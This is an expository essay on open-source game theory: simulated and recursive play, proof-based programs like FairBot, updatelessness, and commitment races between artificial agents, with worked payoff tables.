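*w* = (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*¹⁰ + *p*²⁰ + …) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*¹⁰).

The row agent expects 5*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 2*w*, and the column agent expects 3(1 − *w*).

| *p* | Chance that the real stage is exploitative | Row agent | Column agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 3.31 | 2.54 |
| 0.99 | 10.5% | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Approaching 1 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 |

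Suppose *p* is 0.99 and the column agent has just watched 20 simulations and knows that the row agent is about to defect. The column agent has a 1% chance of being real, in which case it would get 1 by defecting and 0 by complying. It has a 99% chance of being a copy, in which case its defection would lead to mutual defection at every later stage, including the real one. Defecting therefore yields exactly 1. Complying yields 2.69, because the agent's prospects after 20 simulations are the same as they were at the start. At the other stages, defecting would yield only 1.04, as under ordinary grim trigger.

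The column agent complies as long as *p* is above about 0.67, whereas the threshold for equal cooperation is 1/2. If a row agent demanded the same concession at every second stage, its payoff would approach 4 as *p* approached 1, and the column agent's would approach 1.5, which is better than mutual defection. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed can enforce such rules too, since each has access to its own round number. Oesterheld's earlier program cannot count rounds because it has access to only one previous action.

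Simulation can even make both agents worse off. This can't happen in the Dilemma, where the only equilibrium of the base game already gives each player the minmax value. In Chicken, two drivers who randomise independently get 5/3 each on average. If they are patient enough, the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which they crash in three rounds out of five and both swerve in the other two, for an average of 1.2 each. Neither driver departs from this schedule, because the other would then hold her to 1.

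### How the first stage can settle the outcome

When both players mainly respond to what has already happened, the opening move can decide everything that follows. Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. A variant could instead defect immediately with probability ε. When two copies of this variant meet, the last program in each chain of simulations defects and all the others copy it, so both real programs always defect.

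If one player submits each version, let *a* be the probability that the version with the cooperative default cooperates, and *b* the probability that the other version does. Then

*a* = ε + (1 − ε)*b* and *b* = (1 − ε)*a*,

which gives *a* = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.01, both probabilities are close to 1/2, and each player averages about 2.25.

However, a bad default is easier to escape than a bad equilibrium. A player who knows that the other has submitted the defecting version can submit a program that always cooperates. The other program simulates it, observes cooperation and copies it, which gives the cooperating player a payoff of 3(1 − ε), or 2.97, so two copies of the defecting version are not an equilibrium. If both programs always defect, they are in equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only their own program.

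Programs that search for proofs also differ in their defaults. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes FairBot's mirror image, RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. Someone might choose RaifBot to give other programs the benefit of the doubt.

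But two RaifBots defect against each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) proves this for programs that search through long enough proofs. The argument from Löb's theorem that shows two FairBots cooperate also shows that two RaifBots defect.

These results are counterintuitive. RaifBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, so it looks more cooperative than FairBot. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two FairBots would do, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both would defect.

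In Demski's round-by-round calculation, every statement counts as provable in round 0, so FairBot starts by cooperating and RaifBot by defecting. Each program then repeats its opening move in every later round when playing a copy of itself.

| Programs | First stage | Real actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copying programs, cooperative default | C, C | C, C | 3, 3 |
| Two copying programs, defecting default | D, D | D, D | 1, 1 |
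| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | 3, 3 |
| RaifBot and RaifBot | D, D | D, D | 1, 1 |
| FairBot and RaifBot | C, D | D, C | 5, 0 |

In the last row, FairBot sees an early defection and defects from then on, while RaifBot sees early cooperation and cooperates from then on. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same result for programs with a limit on proof length, and list it as an open problem.

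The first stage here is not the one with the shortest searches. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, RaifBot cannot prove even that a constant defector will defect, so it cooperates with everyone. Two RaifBots therefore cooperate if their searches are very short but defect if they are long. Critch and colleagues warn against working upwards from smaller limits, as one would in an iterated game, because each program reasons about an opponent with the same limit as its own. Demski's original picture, in which the choices of agents with less time to think count as the earlier rounds, would give the wrong result for RaifBot.

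### Learning which equilibrium to expect

Demski thinks agents need to learn in order to select an equilibrium, and that models in which they reach one without learning look artificial. An updateless agent is at a disadvantage here. He compares two such agents meeting to people who must write down their decisions simultaneously without seeing each other's.

But learning does not reliably lead to the better equilibrium. Skyrms considers a population in which the more successful strategies spread. If nearly everyone hunts hare, a few stag hunters mostly meet hare hunters and get nothing, so the population returns to hunting hare. Random changes of strategy can tip it either way, but with Skyrms's payoffs, more than three quarters of the hunters must switch to stag before the population abandons hare, while only a little over a quarter must switch to hare before it abandons stag. The population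 therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare. If the hunters stand in a circle and deal only with their neighbours, it settles on hare faster.

Skyrms also describes conditions that favour stag. If one hunter deals with everyone else and rarely changes strategy, the group hunts stag about half the time. If hunters can learn whom to meet, stag hunters find each other and prosper, and others imitate them. This works when hunters change partners much faster than they change strategies.

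Two agents about to play a single game cannot look for other partners. But Skyrms's pessimism depends on the payoffs. With *p* = 0.9 in the Dilemma, grim trigger beats constant defection once more than about 6% of a population uses it, so random changes would favour cooperation.

Which equilibrium the agents reach can depend on the conventions they have learned. Once everyone expects the row agent to defect at every tenth stage, a column agent that has learned this convention does best to comply. Agents that learned different conventions can clash when they meet, even if each convention worked perfectly where it arose.

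### Defaults and fair shares

A designer could build selection into the agent instead of leaving it to experience. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* concludes from RaifBot that an agent can't keep its beliefs separate from its goals when several predictions would each come true if it believed them. The paper proposes giving the agent's prover a list of acceptable outputs for the other program, with the most desirable first. The prover tries to prove that the other program will produce an output as high on the list as possible, and reports an error if it finds no proof for any of them.

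In the Dilemma, both lists begin with the other player's cooperation. In the pub game, Alice's list begins with the Xavier and Bob's with the Yggdrasil. Such a disagreement can lower both players' payoffs when they use copying programs. If Alice's program goes to the Xavier by default and Bob's goes to the Yggdrasil, each real program ends up at each pub about half the time, independently of the other. The friends miss each other half the time and average about 8.25 each. Either would get 10 by always going to the other's favourite.

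Players could instead aim for a division that stands out as fair. In the Dilemma this is mutual cooperation, because the game is symmetric. Demski points out that real games rarely are, and that people then disagree about what is fair. He recommends that an agent neither accept every deal nor refuse outright to cooperate on terms it considers somewhat unfair.

For example, suppose that the column agent regards 3 each as fair and *p* is close to 1. If the row agent insists on defecting at every tenth stage, the column agent can accept with probability 0.9 and otherwise defect for ever. The row agent then expects 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.98, slightly less than the 3 it would get from equal cooperation, so it has no incentive to make the demand. The column agent expects 2.53, compared with 1 if it always refused.

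Two agents with different ideas of fairness still waste something when they refuse each other's terms. According to Demski, the closer their ideas are, the closer they come to an efficient outcome. A harder problem is that the column agent would get 2.7 by always accepting, so its occasional refusals deter the row agent only if the row agent believes they will happen.

### Improvements that leave nobody worse off

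Players who can't agree on what is fair may still agree to make Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. Demski notes that grim trigger need not prevent such changes, since nobody has a reason to punish a player for cooperating more than the rule requires.

Suppose two players in a mutual blackmail equilibrium each cooperate at random 10% of the time and get an average payoff of 1.29. If both raise their rate to 20%, each gets 1.56. But a player who raises its rate alone loses 0.11 while the other gains 0.39, so a player who raises its rate comes out ahead only if the other does too.

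A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off however the agents would have played the original game. Suppose two people send automated cars to play Chicken for them. They could agree to fit brakes that stop the cars just short of a collision, so that each owner gets 0.5 instead of 0 when both cars go straight. The cars would still choose as if a full crash were possible. No other outcome changes, so both owners can accept the brakes without knowing which car will swerve.

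The improvement is safe only if the cars ignore the brakes. If they took the milder result into account and randomised as in the mixed equilibrium, each would swerve with probability 1/5 instead of 1/3, and the owners would average 1.4 instead of 5/3. Even if the cars ignore the brakes, the agreement doesn't help to select an equilibrium, and an owner whose car always gives way still gets 1.

Demski also objects to accepting every Pareto improvement because one improvement can rule out another. Both players gain by moving from mutual defection to an arrangement that gives the row player 1.2 and the column player 4.2. They can't then reach 3 each through Pareto improvements, because the column player would get less. A player who accepts every improvement will therefore end up with poor deals, while two players who both hold out for better deals may get none.

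### Agents who choose whether to take part

Kovarik and colleagues are more optimistic about recursive joint simulation in practice. Players would normally play the base game without simulation. To use the simulation device, each would have to delegate the decision to an agent that the device can simulate, which seems unlikely to happen without the player's consent. If the players would otherwise reach some equilibrium of the base game, they will use the device only if each expects to do better with it. Kovarik and colleagues therefore predict that introducing the device would typically benefit everyone.

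How much this argument excludes depends on what the agents would get without the device. If two drivers in Chicken would otherwise randomise and get 5/3 each, neither would agree to a schedule of crashes that gives them 1.2. If one driver could already expect 5, she would have no reason to take part. In the Dilemma, the agents would otherwise both defect, so the argument excludes almost nothing. The column agent that gives way at every tenth stage gains 1.7 by taking part, and even a player who can expect only 1.2 gains a little.

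Players must also predict which equilibrium they will reach to decide whether to take part, and this is the question the argument was supposed to help answer. A player might refuse to join unless the other accepts worse terms. Consent also plays no role in Demski's wider picture, because an agent does not need another agent's permission to reason about how that agent would act with less time to think.

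### Is there a best player?

None of these proposals works against every opponent, and some theorists think that nothing could. In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one reader argued that multiplayer games have no best player, because which player does best depends on which others exist. The same applies to choosing a theory of how to choose the best player. Another reader supported this by arguing that if a game has several Nash equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent. For example, Alice should go to the Xavier to meet someone who always goes there, but that strategy fails with someone who always goes to the Yggdrasil.

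When programs can read each other's code, no program does best against every opponent. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 3 and a program that always defects gets 5. Against FairBot, the program that always defects gets only 1. A cleverer program might cooperate with FairBot and exploit the unconditional cooperator, but, as a third reader observed, for any strategy of this kind there is another that tries to defect against exactly that strategy.

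Demski agreed that the argument about several equilibria was correct but thought it a bad way to think about games. The concept of a Nash equilibrium assumes that the players know which equilibrium they are in. If a game has several, it is unclear how they could know this, which Demski takes as a reason to doubt the concept. A decision that involves no other agents may also have no option that is best in every possible world, but one can still say which option is best given one's uncertainty. He wants a theory of games that works the same way, with no special rules for reasoning about other agents.

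This doubt weakens the conclusions we can draw from the folk theorem, but it does not affect the equivalence between recursive joint simulation and repeated games, which holds for every pair of strategies, including those that do not form an equilibrium.

One reader defended the standard approach, arguing that game theory doesn't depend on how, or whether, players reason. It applies even to a species of lizard with three competing mating strategies, and it shows that no player alone can reason its way out of a bad equilibrium. Demski thought that better coordination should be possible, though he allowed that it might be wrong to expect it and did not claim that there must be a best strategy.

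Demski also questioned the assumption that players choose the best reply to each other. An agent facing a player who does this should instead choose the policy that draws the most favourable reply. If both agents try this, they face the same problem again, choosing between policies instead of actions, and Demski expects the choice between equilibria to become even harder.

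## When to stop deliberating and commit

An agent that wants a favourable response from another agent has to commit to its policy while the other can still adapt, which is a reason to stop deliberating early. But deliberating longer puts an agent later in logical time and improves its predictions. In Matching Pennies, a player who has predicted the other's choice always wins. In Chicken, a driver who has predicted that the other will go straight does best to swerve, for a payoff of 1, while the driver who committed first gets 5.

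### When only one player can look ahead

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, so there is no infinite regress. She can pay a fee to run the other player's program, see exactly what it will do, and then make the best reply. The other player doesn't learn whether she has paid.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage it. If she trusts the assistant and Bobble has told it to cooperate, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If she trusts it and Bobble has told it to defect, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she walks out in every equilibrium.

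Now suppose Bobble shares the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test it. In one equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice tests the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. Skipping the test saves her $7,000 but costs her $100,000 in 7% of cases, so she is indifferent. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and an average of $150,000/6 = $25,000 by defecting, so it is indifferent too. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

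Each $1,000 off the fee would lower Bobble's defection rate by one percentage point, but Alice would not test more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap simulation creates an equilibrium better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

In other games, the player who can look ahead may lose by it.

| | Left | Right |
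|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is dominant for the column player, so without simulation the row player replies with Down and gets 2. If the column player expects her to simulate him, he does better with Right, because she will then reply with Up and he will get 2 instead of the 1 he would get from Left. Her payoff falls from 2 to 1. When simulation is free, the original equilibrium still exists alongside this one, which is worse for her. But if someone pays her even a little to simulate, simulating becomes her best choice whatever he does, and only the equilibrium that is worse for her remains.

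Similarly, in Chicken, a driver who is paid to simulate the other will always do so, and the other can then go straight and rely on her to swerve. If she instead has to pay a fee to simulate, the equilibrium in which she goes straight survives, because she is already sure that the other will swerve. The equilibrium in which both randomise survives only if the fee is at least 2/3, because seeing the other's move would raise her average payoff from 5/3 to 7/3.

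Simulation can even harm both players. In another of the paper's examples, two people could start a business together, and one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, she would steal the money. Her partner would foresee this and refuse to join, so both would miss out on the profits.

These results assume that the simulator always makes the best reply to what she sees. If she instead went straight whatever she saw, the other driver would gain nothing by going straight, but she has to adopt that policy before she looks.

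### Choosing a policy after brief thought

Demski proposed a way to do this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how the agent uses the results. In Chicken, one such policy is to go straight whatever the longer run shows, and another is to work out what the other driver will do and make the best reply. Demski showed that the method handles several problems that had seemed to require a logically updateless agent. He did not expect it to give the kind of insight that a real solution would.

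One available policy is to put off the real choice until the agent has thought for longer. Demski therefore writes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later. This option makes policy selection much like UDT 2, a related design that decides as it goes along how long to think about the best policy.

The option to stop deliberating and commit only helps an agent that knows when to use it. Its early beliefs must at least be good enough for it to tell how unreliable they are. If a driver's inductor has run so briefly that it wrongly assigns a 90% probability to the other driver giving way, she may bind herself to going straight when a few more steps would have changed her mind. Ideally, early beliefs would allow for everything that later calculation might show, so that the policy would respond sensibly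 to all of it. Demski reports that nobody has found such beliefs.

The agent therefore needs to run the inductor long enough to avoid chaotic early beliefs, but not so long that it learns things it would have done better to ignore. In a comment on Demski's 2017 post, Richard_Ngo suggested adding another layer, in which an even shorter run decides how to use the short run. For example, if the full calculation takes a million steps and each shorter run takes the square root of the number of steps in the one above it, the short run takes 1,000 steps and the even shorter run takes about 32. But the agent's decision then depends on its beliefs after about 32 steps, which are likely to be its worst.

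### A race to know less

An agent that uses policy selection does well in Chicken against an opponent that simply responds to it. Demski describes what happens when two such agents meet as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to settle its policy first but also to understand how the other will respond, and an agent that lets what it learns about the other affect its choice is no longer first.

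An agent that tries to get ahead by moving up a level also has to choose from a much larger set of policies, and to do so faster and in a simpler, more predictable way. A driver in Chicken has two actions. Four policies specify an action for each action of the other driver, and 16 specify an action for each of those four policies. One level higher, there are 65,536.

Demski concludes that deciding on policies early doesn't solve the basic coordination problem. A simple model supports him. Suppose each driver either commits at once to going straight or waits. A driver who waits will see any commitment the other has made and swerve. If both wait, they agree to take turns or toss a coin, which is worth 3 to each.

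| | Wait | Commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Commit** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken. If neither driver can see whether the other is committing, then in the symmetric equilibrium each commits with probability 2/3 and they crash with probability 4/9, as often as if they had randomised between swerving and going straight.

In the comments on the 2019 essay, readers disagreed about whether an agent can lose by thinking longer. One reader argued that it can't, and described an agent that looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get at least this much" and takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, this agent swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. A second reader imagined playing against such an agent that had enough computing power to simulate him. He said he would go straight, because the agent would foresee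 this and swerve. The first reader agreed that someone who takes the consistency of arithmetic for granted could beat the agent this way, even though the agent has far more computing power. The second reader added that thinking longer can also make an agent too hard to predict, so that it misses opportunities to cooperate.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem*, which considers "consequentialists", agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats. An agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the others do. Kokotajlo notes that this can be true even in repeated games where reputation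 matters, because of the folk theorem.

"First" here refers to an agent's own subjective timeline, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at every point it gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that commits on Monday has not moved first if it worked out on Sunday what another agent would commit to on Friday. If two agents commit before either has learned about the other, neither adapts, as when both drivers in Chicken throw their steering wheels out of the window.

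Kokotajlo describes two artificial agents that think briefly about bargaining and then alter themselves so that they will punish anyone who bullies them. One agent counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

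The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can conflict. If agents A and B have 100 units to divide, and B has no use for more than 50, the Nash solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds and B one third, because A can use up to 100 units and B only 50. If A follows the second solution and demands 67 units, while B follows the first and demands 50, each regards the other as a bully and must fight.

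Kokotajlo considers the objection that capable agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. He replies that an agent weighs the benefit of more thought against the advantage of committing before others do, and that this advantage pushes it to commit much earlier than would otherwise be best. Each agent benefits from committing early, even though all of them would benefit if everyone learned more first. He also considers the objection that people rarely make such threats, and replies that an agent that can alter its own code can bind itself for life, which people can't easily do. He wasn't certain that the problem is a big one. He writes that he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything.

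### Do the agents have to hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argues that the agents are not really under time pressure. An agent has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, but it chooses when to read it. Until then, it can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't simulate the other agent or become too complicated for the other to simulate.

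The essay also proposes a conditional commitment that limits the damage if both agents demand too much. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits to demanding 51% without looking at the other's commitment. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%. It then destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty makes the other agent's shortfall worse and so leads to another, but the shares settle at a value *s* for which

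*s* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *s*).

Each agent therefore ends up with 47%.

The further penalty deters greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% at no risk, since it would get 70% if the other demanded only 30%, and 49% if the other demanded 51%. With the penalty, an agent that demands 70% when the other demands 51% gets only 28%, and the other gets 9%. However, the rule only prevents heavy losses when the demands add up to little more than 100%. If both agents demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything.

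The author soon began to doubt the main argument, at first because an agent might imagine the other accurately without meaning to. A few days later, he noticed what he called a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception to its commitment and give in to anyone who issued an ultimatum before realising it would make this exception. The exception seems harmless because it doesn't reward anyone who knows about it. But if agents adopt it, those who blindly commit to an ultimatum will win, which restarts the race to commit.

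A commenter argued that refusing an ultimatum punishes the other agent's earlier decision to become immovable, so agents that expect refusal have less reason to make that decision. The author thought this might be a better argument than his own. It works only if the agent deciding whether to become immovable can foresee the refusal, even if that agent is much simpler than the one that will refuse.

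### Which information to act on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected to Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) by arguing that an updateless agent is free to learn anything, because it reacts to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. If he is right, updateless agents never have to avoid information, so they don't need to race to commit.

Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which information should affect the agent's actions. A driver who responds to what the other driver does avoids a crash with someone who would never swerve, but lets others exploit her. Soto argued that no rule gives the right answer for all possible beliefs, and that the agent has to decide before it knows whether responding is worthwhile.

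For example, suppose a driver in Chicken believes that the other driver will go straight regardless of her policy with probability *c*, and will otherwise foresee her policy and make the best reply to it. If her policy is always to go straight, her expected payoff is 5(1 − *c*). If her policy is to swerve when he goes straight, he will go straight in both cases, and she gets 1. She should therefore refuse to swerve if *c* is less than 4/5. If two updateless drivers both believe this of each other, with *c* below 4/5, they crash, although each chose the best policy given its initial beliefs.

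More intelligence may not help agents coordinate. Soto compares beating a human at Go with beating a copy of oneself. A stronger player finds the human easier to beat, but the copy gets stronger too. Similarly, more intelligent agents may find better ways to coordinate, but also to gain an advantage over each other.

One commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their own computations but not on what they observe. The commenter argued that agents would then never have an incentive to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races would end reasonably. Demski had leaned towards a similar division because it would help agents learn about each other. Soto doubted that computation and observation can be sharply separated, and pointed out that other agents might still profit by refusing to update on computations. A driver who works out that the other is committed to going straight,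 and updates on it, will swerve and get a payoff of 1. The commenter accepted such losses in order to avoid the problems that updatelessness about logic creates. Soto thinks almost all deliberation is probably mostly safe, because of the heuristics and values that agents happen to have.

### Possibilities the agent had not considered

An agent that commits early may also have failed to think of a relevant possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) discusses this problem using a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a perfect predictor. She gets 0 if she goes straight and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, and expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. But the predictor goes straight, and she realizes only then that it may be "crazy", meaning that it goes straight against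 everyone.

A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore the new possibility and stick to its plan. An open-minded one asks what probability it would have been right to give crazy predictors at the outset, had it thought of them, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is *c*, Alice's expected payoff is −10*c* if her policy is to go straight and −1 if her policy is to swerve when the predictor goes straight. She should swerve if *c* is more than 1/10. The threshold is lower than 4/5 because a crash is much worse here.

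A normal predictor can exploit this open-mindedness. It goes straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors, so she swerves and gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal under the revised beliefs and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the policy that is optimal under the revised beliefs, even though other agents can sometimes exploit it.

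Alice could instead set aside some probability from the start for possibilities she hasn't thought of. According to a reply in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, this could reduce the risk of bad commitments. But once she thought of crazy predictors specifically, she would still have to decide whether to judge her policy by her old beliefs or by revised ones.

Open-mindedness may not end the race either. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if a fixed policy is easier for other agents to simulate, because being easier to simulate would make its commitment more effective. They also leave logical uncertainty aside, so their results don't directly cover an agent that changes its mind because it has finished a calculation.

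### A limited number of simulations

In recursive joint simulation, the simulations stop at random, so an agent never knows whether its stage is the last. But in practice, simulations cost money, and the device that runs them may have a limited budget.

Suppose the device's continuation probability is 0.8 for each of the first three simulations and 0 for the fourth. The procedure is then equivalent to a four-round repeated game whose rounds are weighted by the probabilities in the second column.

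| Simulations seen | Probability that the real encounter is at this stage | Probability that an agent at this stage is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 100% |

Kovarik and colleagues give the same weights in their paper on recursive joint simulation, but their list of continuation probabilities contains an extra 0.8.

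In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that has seen three simulations knows that it is real, so it defects. Cooperation then unravels back to the first stage, as in any Dilemma with a known last round, and both real agents get 1. Without a limit on simulations, a continuation probability of 0.8 would sustain cooperation, since grim trigger needs only 1/2.

Raising the limit does not change the equilibrium, but it greatly reduces the temptation to defect. Suppose the device can run up to 50 simulations and both agents plan to play grim trigger. An agent can gain only by planning to defect at the last possible stage, where it would get 5 instead of 3. The probability of reaching that stage is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, so this plan raises its expected payoff by only about 0.00003. Agents could cooperate if they ignored such small gains when choosing their plans and then kept to those plans.

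Limited simulation can also work in games with several equilibria. Kovarik and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Benoît and Krishna, who showed that a version of the folk theorem holds for some finitely repeated games. Chicken with the device described above is an example. The drivers plan to swerve if they have seen fewer than three simulations, and to randomise as in the mixed equilibrium if they have seen three. If one driver goes straight too early, the other goes straight at every later stage, so the offender has to swerve and gets a payoff of 1.

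A driver who has seen two simulations expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5/3, or about 1.93, if she swerves, and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8, if she goes straight. Swerving is better, and its advantage is larger at earlier stages. At the start, each driver expects about 2.32, compared with 5/3 if they randomise without the device.

### Who decides when thinking stops

The table compares several ways to end the agents' deliberation. It leaves out uncertainty about the other agent's type, which can restore cooperation before a known limit.

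| What ends the deliberation | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, known number of simulations | Both defect | Earlier stages can serve as a coin toss | Proof |
| Chance, up to a known limit | Both defect | Both can do better than by randomising in a single play | Proof |
| Chance, with no limit | Cooperation is possible if *p* is at least 1/2 | The folk theorem applies if *p* is close to 1 | Proof |
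| One player's choice to simulate the other | Both defect | The simulated driver may exploit the simulator | Proof, if the simulator always makes the best reply |
| Each agent's own choice | An agent that knows it has stopped gains by defecting | Both may commit too early | Informal argument |

If the device always runs three simulations, for example, the four stages have weights 0, 0, 0 and 1. Kovarik and colleagues say that simulation then doesn't help at all. This is true in the Dilemma, but the coin toss makes it false in Chicken.

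An agent that thinks on its own has no outside device to stop it at random. If it tosses a biased coin after each stage of reasoning and stops with probability 1 − *p*, it sees the result, so when it has to stop, it knows that its next action counts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it then does better by defecting, even if nobody else could have predicted when it would stop. The last stage therefore has to be unpredictable to the agent itself, as it is in recursive joint simulation, where agents choose their actions before they can find out whether the stage is real.

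The agent could avoid this by choosing its action for each stage before the toss, if it couldn't change those choices afterwards. Oesterheld's program tosses its own coin successfully because it only follows instructions that someone else wrote. An agent that is free to reconsider would first need to bind itself, and would again have to decide how long to think before doing so. No theorem in this literature predicts when two agents will stop deliberating if each chooses for itself.
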